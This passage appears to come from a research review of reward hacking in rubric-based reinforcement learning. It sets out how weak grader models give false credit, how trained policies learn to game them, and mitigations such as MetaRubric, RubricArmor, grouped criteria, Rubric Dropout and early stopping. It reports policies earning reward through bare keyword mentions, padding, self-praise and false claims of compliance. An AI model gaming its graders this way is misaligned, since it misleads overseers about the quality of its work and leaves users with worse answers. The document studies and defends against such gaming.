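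Some of the early gain was real. The reference score rose at first even with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, though much less than the training reward. At the first check in medicine, at least one reference grader supported 61% of the newly earned credit, by weight. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark graded here by GPT-4.1, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3 out of 100 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain over the untrained model. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6.

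So a developer who stopped the weak-grader run at step 200 would have had a better model than one who let it finish. The developer could not have seen this from the training reward, which kept rising until the end or close to it.

### Larger policies and human experts

To see whether only small models behave this way, the group repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For both, the false share of new credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter policy. This happened even though the larger policies were better at medicine, as shown by their higher scores from the reference graders. All three policies belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the largest is still far smaller than a frontier model. Each configuration was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary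 between training runs.

The rates depend on the reference graders being right. Medical and science experts had marked answers to 100 prompts in each subject, giving about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The group compared the experts' "fail" verdicts with the cases in which all three reference graders rejected a criterion. Agreement was 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, on a 100-point measure that weights passes and failures equally, which is about as well as individual reference graders did. A unanimous rejection is therefore strong evidence of false credit, though experts might overturn some. The experts marked ordinary answers, and the reference graders may be less reliable on the text that policies write late in training.

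### The overclaim fraction

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. They used a single stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reference. They tested the policies on rubrics unlike the training ones, using HealthBench-Hard (1,000 difficult medical prompts with physicians' criteria) and 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

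Their measure, the overclaim fraction, is the share of criteria that the training grader passes and the reference grader rejects. In the standard runs, without the group's remedy, it averaged 40.4% over steps 400 to 600 on HealthBench-Hard for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47.1% for the 4-billion one and 57.6% for the smallest. On ResearchQA, the figures were 37.3%, 46.7% and 48.3%.

These are shares of all the criteria, including those that both graders fail. The share of credits that are false is higher, and can be calculated from the group's detailed counts at step 600. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

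| Policy and benchmark | Passed by training grader | Passed by reference grader | Overclaim fraction | False share of credits | Share of rejected criteria that the training grader passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 87.7% | 48.7% | 41.5% | 47% | 81% |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 48% | 80% |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 87.7% | 43.4% | 46.9% | 53% | 83% |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 92.2% | 38.1% | 54.1% | 59% | 87% |

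The last column shows that by the end of training, GPT-4o-mini could barely tell met criteria from unmet ones in these answers. It passed at least 80% of the criteria that the reference grader rejected. On the untrained answers that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, it passed roughly 15% of unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different policies, prompts and reference graders, but those differences alone can't explain a gap this large.

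The last column also explains most of the difference between policy sizes. The 4-billion-parameter policy has a higher overclaim fraction mainly because it leaves more criteria unmet, and the grader passes a similar share of unmet criteria for both policies.

The 8-billion-parameter policies earned 98.0% of the available reward on the training prompts in medicine and 94.8% in science. Over the same steps, the reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, and on ResearchQA it fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

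Yang and colleagues argue that this decline is better evidence than the size of the gap between the two graders. A reference grader that was merely strict would score every answer lower, but its scores wouldn't fall while the training grader's rose. The size of the gap is indeed a poor guide. On HealthBench-Hard it grew from 29 points to 44, so about two thirds of the final gap was there at the start. They concede that their argument fails if the reference grader's errors change as the answers change. For example, the reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might become harsher than a physician on long, repetitive text.

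### Physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar count in its appendix. The researchers took medical answers from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model and from three rubric-trained policies that differed only in random seed. Two models then graded each policy's answers against about 8,000 physician-written criteria. The more lenient grader was Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, Doubao-mini. The stricter one was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

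The share of criteria that only Doubao-lite passed was 27.5% before training and 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1% after training for the three policies. Like the overclaim fraction, these are shares of all the criteria. Doubao-lite's average score on the same criteria was 78.0 before training and 69.8 after. Dividing the shares by these scores suggests that the false share of its credits rose from about 35% to about 64%. This is approximate because the scores are weighted and the counts behind the shares aren't.

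Whatever the policies had learned to write also worked on these criteria, even though none of them counted toward the reward. Doubao-lite did detect some of the damage, since its own score for the answers fell by eight points.

These figures depend heavily on which model is the stricter grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives the untrained model's answers a score of 54.1 and GPT-5.6-luna gives them 33.7, so using GPT-5.6-luna as the reference would probably have raised the count of false credits both before and after training. The change after training is more reliable than the level, because both graders gave the trained policies less than half the untrained model's score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.62 against their 0.65 on a balanced measure where 1 is perfect. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against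 0.57.

### How independent the measurements are

All three studies found that false credit is common under a weak grader and grows with training, but their setups overlap. All three trained Qwen models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and drew their medical rubrics from RubricHub. Mahmoud and Yang both work at Scale AI, and both groups used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning, also gives the rise from 39% to 65%, but it takes the figure from Mahmoud and colleagues, so it isn't a fourth measurement.

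The choice of GPT-4o-mini as the grader matters most. Mahmoud and colleagues picked it because it ranked near the bottom of their candidates, and it dates from 2024. Cheap graders have improved since. By the same arithmetic as before, about a fifth of GPT-5-mini's credits would have been false before training, compared with 31% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. It is hard to guess from two graders whether GPT-5-mini's exploitation rate would climb, like GPT-4o-mini's, or stay flat, like GPT-OSS-120B's.

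### What other training reports add

Other reports on rubric training seldom give enough information to calculate a rate of false credit. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the usual published score is rubric coverage, the quantity that training pushes up. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also calls such a score "by itself uninformative", because it rises whether the policy improves or merely learns the grader's quirks. A report that gives only this score doesn't show whether false credit occurred, so it shouldn't count as a case in which nobody found any.

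The expert-guided study is also the best example of a favorable result that passed an outside check. It trained a system to retrieve documents and answer questions from them, using a rubric distilled from the judgment of subject-matter experts. Two outside models, one from a different model family than the training grader, then rated the answers from 1 to 10 using a reference answer but not the rubric. The gains held up on three measures that didn't depend on the training grader. This result shows that rubric training need not make answers worse, but it doesn't rule out false credit, because an overall rating can improve while the training grader still passes many unmet criteria.

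*Judging the Judges* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base five times with Gunjal and colleagues' method, using the same rubrics but a different grader each time. On the English part of HealthBench, the policies scored between 29.6 and 33.9, while the untrained model scored 25.7. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, they scored between 34.5 and 40.6. The choice of grader made about as much difference as training did. Several graders also produced policies that gave much longer answers. The study compares the policies' results rather than the graders' verdicts, so the spread could come from false credit, credit wrongly refused, or the graders' preferences.

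*Chasing the Tail* reports that rubric rewards substantially reduce over-optimization, in which a policy earns high rewards for poor answers. This is compatible with the measured rates, because a rubric can be harder to exploit than a learned reward model and still give a policy a lot of undeserved credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) for the concern that gains may not carry over to a stronger evaluator when a model grades itself. They also cite *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research assistant on rubrics that change during training, for the argument that fixed rubrics miss failures that emerge as the model changes. Both are reasons to expect false credit, but neither measures how often it occurs. Their list of early signs of hacking doesn't include Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 project by Mu and colleagues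 that used explicit rules to train models for safety, but that omission doesn't show whether hacking occurred there.

More recent work has begun to evaluate policies with judges other than those used in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains policies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, then uses a panel of three stronger judges to score them on a separate test set.

| Report | Model and task | Evidence besides the training reward | Result |
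|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025 | Instruction following | Samples of answers | Early models sometimes wrote an overview in place of the response |
| Gunjal and colleagues, 2025 | 7B models, medicine and science | HealthBench score | Relative gains of up to 31% over a grader that saw no rubric |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, instruction following | Printed answers | Self-praise and false claims of compliance |
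| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B, medicine and science | Three reference graders | 39–75% of new credits false under a weak grader, 15–28% under a strong one |
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, instruction following and medicine | Separate scores for the rubric and a planted shortcut | Six of eight planted shortcuts spread |
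| Ryu and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | GPT-5.4 judging without the rubric | It preferred the trained model's answer in 10.6% of comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B, medicine and science | One stronger grader | 37–58% of all criteria falsely credited late in training |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, medicine | One stronger grader | Falsely credited criteria rose from 28% to 44–46% |
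| *Judging the Judges*, 2026 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Outside benchmarks, five training graders | All five policies improved, by very different amounts |
| *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026 | Question answering with retrieval | Two outside judges without the rubric | Gains held up |

The table isn't a random sample of rubric training. Researchers studying reward hacking have reason to choose a setup in which it will occur, such as a weak grader and a long run, and the highest rates come from their studies. Developers trying to build a good model have less reason to re-grade their training verdicts. The table includes none of the commercial models that most people use. The measured rates are therefore good evidence of what can happen under common research settings but a poor guide to how often reward hacking happens in practice.

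### How much of the false credit is keyword mention?

None of these studies counted keyword mentions, but Mahmoud and colleagues' error types allow a rough estimate. The type closest to a bare keyword mention, topical alignment, made up 21.1% of all false credits. By the end of the weak-grader medical run, 65% of new credits were false, so about 14% of new credits (21.1% of 65%) would be false credits for topical alignment.

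A wider definition also counts answers that make the main claim but lack the required reason or contrast, which were 16.6% of false credits. The two types together make up 37.7% of false credits, or about 25% of all new credits late in training, when 65% were false. So in that run, about 14% to 25% of new credits late in training may have gone to answers that mentioned a requirement without meeting it. The same calculation gives 8% to 15% at the first check, when 39% of new credits were false, and 3% to 8% with GPT-OSS-120B in medicine.

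This estimate is calculated, not measured, and it rests on several assumptions. It applies error shares pooled from all four runs to each individual run, which is the safest of the assumptions because the mix of errors hardly changed between runs. The error shares count every case equally, while the exploitation rate weights each criterion. If the criteria that attract topical errors tend to have low weights, the estimate is too high.

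A larger doubt is that the error types classify grading mistakes, so the estimate may be too high if some of the misgraded answers contain no keyword at all. It may also be too low, because it leaves out two-part criteria that the grader passed based on one part. These make up 32.9% of false credits, and some of the answers may have mentioned the other part. If all of them did, and if short lists also counted, the late figure for the weak medical run would rise to nearly half of new credits, though it is unlikely to be that high.

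The estimate also leaves out criteria that ask only for a mention, since neither the exploitation rate nor the overclaim fraction counts credit for those. The best available figure comes from the gains by category in the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B. Topic mentions and safety disclaimers contributed a little over a quarter of the total gain, or about half if lists of items are included.

Those shares are based on what the criteria allowed, so they don't show what the answers contained. A policy may have met a disclaimer criterion with careful advice about when to see a doctor, or a list criterion with items that it then explained. The two estimates also can't be added together, because one is a share of new credits under a weak grader and the other is a share of the total gain under a strong one.

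## What stops a rubric reward from paying for mentions?

Answer B, the thin warfarin reply, earned eight points because the grader was lenient and four because two criteria required only a mention. A better grader can remove the first eight points, and better criteria the other four. Developers can also change how they combine the verdicts into a reward, or which criteria count at each training step. Researchers have tried all four approaches, mostly with small Qwen models and often on medical questions, and each has helped only partly.

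### A better grader, or better questions for a cheap one

Using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini kept the share of new credits that were false from growing during training. Mahmoud and colleagues give cost as one reason that weak graders remain common. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, list prices of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for GPT-4o-mini, their training grader, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, their reference grader.

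Their science set has 29,418 prompts and they sampled 16 answers to each, so one pass takes about 470,000 grading calls. If each call read 3,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 (invented figures), the pass would cost about $500 with GPT-4o-mini and $11,300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company could afford the higher price for one important run, but a university group training twenty policies to compare settings probably couldn't pay it for each one.

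A stronger grader still applies a weak rubric as written. Even when the medical policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who weren't given the rubric ranked its answers below the untrained model's.

*MetaRubric* changes what the grader has to decide. The method grew out of a deletion test on 1,000 answers that had passed during training. GPT-5.5 edited each answer in two ways, once removing everything the criterion required and once removing the generic statements.

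When the required content was removed from answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. The paper calls this vacuous credit, meaning false credit for something the answer leaves out entirely. When only generic statements were removed, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing required content instead of generic statements therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 points.

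The 82.0% may somewhat overstate how often a grader misses a deletion. Some of the 1,000 answers may have originally passed by mistake, with little or no required content to delete. Passing them again would still be false credit, but it would be weaker evidence of how the grader responds to a change in the answer.

MetaRubric has the grader give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back that up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

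credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose a criterion worth 5 points asks for an explanation of the bleeding risk. A grader gives Answer B 0.9 for satisfaction because it says that the drugs interact, but 0.2 for coverage because it gives no mechanism. B then receives 0.2 × 5 = 1 point instead of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A cap also keeps the total reward from exceeding a score for how well the answer's claims are supported overall, and a multiplier can halve the reward if the answer is padded, incoherent or off topic.

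The same grader gives all three scores, so if it mistakes "can interact" for an explanation, it might also report that the explanation is there. The reward therefore includes a check that doesn't depend on the grader. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the answer and then answers multiple-choice questions about the facts it should contain. The researchers kept only questions that this model got wrong without the answer. If asked what the antibiotic does to warfarin in the body, the model would have to guess from Answer B, even if B repeated the word "interact" many times.

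To measure what the evidence checks contribute, the researchers removed only the coverage and support scores and the cap. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this lowered the accuracy score by 1.22 points from 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, and by 2.59 points from 26.35 on a benchmark of questions about dental X-rays. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric scored 10.56 on HealthBench-Hard, so the checks may account for about half of the method's advantage on that benchmark.

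Each of these figures comes from one training run. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that, among other differences, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, reached 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard without any of MetaRubric's changes. The ablation also measures benchmark scores, which can change for reasons other than false credit.

MetaRubric has the grader score its evidence rather than quote the passage that earned the credit. Requiring a quotation should help when the grader credits content it has only inferred, an error that made up 17.9% of the false credits Mahmoud and colleagues sorted. For example, a grader that has to copy out the sentence stating that the antibiotic can raise the INR will find none in Answer B. Quoting should help less when the answer has a sentence on the right topic that doesn't meet the criterion, because the grader can quote it and give credit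 anyway. These are predictions from the error types. A direct test would grade the same late-training answers with and without a required quotation, but no rubric-training study seems to have published one.

### Repairing the criteria before training

*MetaRubric* also rewrites criteria. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response mentions only that guidelines differ by region, and the grader passes it. That pass would arguably be correct if the criterion were worded "considers the patient's location", but changing the wording to "asks for the patient's location" makes it clearly wrong.

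MetaRubric makes such changes during training, using the policy's own answers to find loose wording. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find it beforehand. (This is not the group behind Rubric Dropout.) Their system, RubricArmor, has one language model attack a rubric and another repair it:

1. The attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
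2. The grader checks that the answer does pass every criterion, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. The repairer rewrites the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid ones have survived.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the continent.

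For the warfarin rubric, an attacker could write an answer that explains the interaction, lists three warning signs and advises the call, but says only that INR monitoring is important. This answer passes all four criteria even under a strict grader. The judge might object that the user doesn't learn when to have the test, and the repairer could then require the answer to recommend a test within a few days of starting the antibiotic.

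The researchers measured rubric quality on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric is right about a pair if the better answer scores higher, and a tie counts as half. RubricArmor averaged 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

Having the attacker write a deliberately flawed answer mattered. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The repairs didn't work by making rubrics longer, as the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

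Repair helped less when the model writing the rubrics already wrote good ones. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, it raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but that of GLM-5.1's rubrics only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

The group then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though many of its margins over the next-best method were below one point. A more telling difference appeared when one benchmark corrected for answer length. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the strongest competitor led slightly on plain win rate (39.99% against 39.64%), but RubricArmor led after the correction (33.64% against 31.89%). So its policy relied less on long answers, which the group treats as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

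It is unclear how well this would work on the medical rubrics described earlier. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks, which is easy on a rubric with four or five criteria and hard on one with thirty. But a policy in training can still collect five easy points from a rubric on which no attacker has gotten full marks. The loop also relies on its grader, GPT-4.1-mini in these experiments. If the grader is too lenient and passes a bad answer, the repairer will rewrite criteria that had nothing wrong with them, although this grader will at least apply the new ones correctly to that answer.

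One result from *MetaRubric* is a reason not to rely on wording alone. The method revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training. The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch on the finished rubric, with no further revision. That policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 10.56 for GRPO with the original rubric. The paper suggests that revisions suited to a policy's late mistakes may not suit its early ones. Each setting was run only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

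### Criteria that count only together

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missing explanation with cheap items elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* removes part of this trade by sorting the criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

Sₖ = ∏ qᵢ  Wₖ = Σ |wᵢ|  R = Σ WₖSₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and the product and the first sum run over the criteria in group k. For a criterion with negative weight, complying means avoiding the fault. Wₖ is the total weight of the group, so an answer that fails a single criterion loses all of it.

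In the warfarin rubric, this means pairing the explanation of the bleeding risk with INR monitoring (5 + 2 = 7 points) and the warning signs with the call to the prescriber (3 + 2 = 5 points).

| Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B, strict grader | Answer B, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the bleeding risk and names INR monitoring | 7 | met | not met | met |
| Lists three warning signs and advises the call | 5 | not met | not met | met |
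| Reward with groups | 12 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0/12 = 0 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| Reward with the plain sum | 12 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With a strict grader, grouping removes the four points Answer B earned for its two mentions. It also removes Answer A's two points for advising the call, because Answer A lists no warning signs. A lenient grader that passes all four criteria also passes both groups, so grouping does not change the score or correct false credit.

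Grouping criteria might even make false credit easier to get. The grader in this study returned one verdict per group, so each group became a compound criterion. Missing a part of a compound criterion was the most common grading error that Mahmoud and colleagues found. But a grader that judges the parts separately has to be wrong about every unmet part before the group earns credit. Counting false credits under grouped rewards would show which effect is larger.

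Grouping also changes how strongly training pushes the policy toward each item. In the simple model from the previous section, the policy named INR monitoring in 30% of answers and explained the risk correctly in 1%. The push was 0.42 toward the name and 0.05 toward the explanation. If the two items count only together and occur independently, the push toward the name is 7 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.015, and the push toward the explanation is 7 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.021. The push toward the explanation is now larger, but both are so small that the policy may learn little from either. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

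In the full method, ProRubric, a language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends in a failure clause. This clause names something that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. For the user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the answer omits urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as not urgent. Penalty criteria can work similarly. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and for the positive criteria.

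The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, averaged over three runs. The physicians' criteria are again the held-out ones, and rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
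| Rewritten groups, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (full method) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them produced 8.9 of the 10.8 points that the full method gained over the plain sum. The rewriting and the failure clauses together added the other 1.9, which is less than the spread between training runs. The three runs with grouped original criteria scored 38.8, 31.9 and 33.9. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave the grouped originals 22.4, the full method 20.3 and the plain sum 14.4. There is little sign that the new wording helped in medicine.

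In science, however, the full method recovered 7.5 points on a general measure of appropriateness, while grouping the original criteria, rewriting them one by one, or using an overall rating each recovered at most 3.2. The science criteria already required work such as derivations, so a policy had few chances to earn reward for bare mentions. The researchers think that long lists of demanding criteria overload the grader.

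In the last row of the table, a grader that read the whole original checklist and gave one overall rating did as well as the full method, with no groups and no rewriting, which complicates the case for groups. It also did as well with an 8-billion-parameter policy, scoring 47.6 against the full method's 45.8. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results from an overall rating. The researchers therefore don't claim that an all-or-nothing rule is the best choice. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

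Another approach keeps the criteria separate but records which ones depend on others, which requires someone to annotate the dependencies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contrasts this method with its own groups of criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses the dependencies to adjust the credit for each criterion before adding it up. In the warfarin rubric, credit for INR monitoring could depend on the explanation that makes it relevant, while advice to call the prescriber would count regardless.

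Under every reward in the table, the trained policy scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Group scores are still summed, so a policy can make up for failing one group by completing another, and adding material can still help complete a group. Answers averaged 3,000 characters before training, 11,700 with the plain sum and 9,800 under the full method. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether the policy trained with the full method was better than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

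Two additions closed more of the gap. The first was a fixed criterion, added to every rubric, that the answer must address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised the plain sum from 26.0 to 34.2 and the full method from 36.8 to 43.1, but the researchers left it out of their method because it nearly repeats the physicians' criteria. The second was a moderate KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the untrained model. It raised the full method to 48.0 but lowered its coverage from 35.0 to 30.5. The plain sum with the same penalty scored only 27.9.

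The best result on the physicians' criteria came from a policy that never trained on a rubric reward. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate answers published with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. It scored 66.3, above the untrained model, and matched the full method on coverage. Because the policy only imitated finished answers, it could not search for text that a grader would overrate. It also improved on tests of writing and dialogue but got worse on two question-answering tests, one of them medical. The largest loss was on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points and the full method gained seven.

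### Redrawing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target each time a prompt recurs. Rubric Dropout, proposed by Yang and colleagues, computes the reward from a random subset of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It requires no extra grading calls, because the grader still judges every criterion and the method leaves some verdicts out of the sum. The name comes from neuron dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

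All the answers in a GRPO group share the same selection of criteria, called a mask. If each answer had its own mask, one might score higher only because its mask left out a criterion that it failed. In the previous section's warfarin example, all four answers advise the call but only one names INR monitoring. If the mask removes the INR criterion, all four tie and naming INR monitoring gets no reinforcement. If it removes the warning signs instead, the answer that names INR monitoring scores 4/9 and the others 2/9, and its advantage is 1.73, the same as with the full rubric. Dividing the scores by the remaining weight doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO's standardization cancels any factor that the whole group shares.

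When dropout removes one criterion in four at random, a bare mention of a keyword is still reinforced at full strength three times out of four. Dropout makes the credit for a mention intermittent, but it doesn't favor an explanation over a bare mention. Yang and colleagues show that, before division by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor. It also adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. They suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks, but call this an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

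That intuition may not hold for template criteria such as "uses clear language". The method draws a separate mask for each prompt, so at any step about half the prompts would still reward a habit that satisfies the template. The policy still gets a signal at every step, though a weaker one.

The table compares ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter policies with training that drops about half of the criteria. The reference scores come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA.

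| Measure | Medicine, ordinary | Medicine, dropout | Science, ordinary | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Best reference score during the run | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Training reward on the full rubric | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Before rounding, the gains in the late reference score are 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. They persisted when the group continued training for two full passes through the data. Much of the medical improvement was on criteria about taking the user's context into account, which a policy can't satisfy with a stock heading. The reference grader's pass rate on these criteria at step 600 rose from 31.3% to 44.0%.

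The science gain looks reliable, but the medical gain may not be. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, while ordinary training averaged 23.2. The medical gain at 8 billion parameters is smaller than the difference between those two runs, and it comes from a single run. Removing too many criteria also lowered the medical score, which fell half a point below ordinary training when about 60% were removed.

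Dropout works less well when criteria repeat one another. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, one criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires a short explanation linking the risk to it, and two more cover the same anatomy. If a mask removes each criterion independently half the time, it removes all four only about 6% of the time, and otherwise a policy can still get some reward by repeating the phrase. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a unit, so it removes all four half the time.

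Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size that Yang and colleagues compared. The largest gain, in medicine at 4 billion parameters, comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1, so the consistent direction across the six comparisons is better evidence than any single gain.

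Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria meant to best separate good answers from bad ones. They used a published method called POW3R, which raises the weight of criteria on which a group's answers disagree most. In medicine it averaged 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and its overclaim fraction of 42.2% was the highest of any 8-billion-parameter medical run. They attribute this to POW3R concentrating pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

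The simple model of the warfarin rubric supports this. Disagreement is greatest when about half the answers pass and almost zero when nearly all fail, so a name that appears in 30% of answers would gain weight and an explanation that appears in 1% would lose it. The policy already learns the name faster for the same reason, so the reweighting would add to that advantage. However, the 1.2-point loss is smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs, and the group used POW3R without its usual smoothing over time.

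Dropout does not change how the grader judges each criterion. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini still passed 88.3% of the science criteria for the policy trained with half the rubric removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected about 39% of those passes, compared with 48% after ordinary training.

Stopping earlier would have helped more. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5 around step 200, ten points above the late average with dropout. Yang and colleagues identified the peak with the expensive grader, which a developer would have to run throughout training to do the same. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. At each check, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how likely the policy is to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

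gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, what the rubric would have called for. In all four main runs, its correlation with the reference graders' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peak is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak in every run. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but stopping at the peak doesn't remove any tricks the policy has learned by then.
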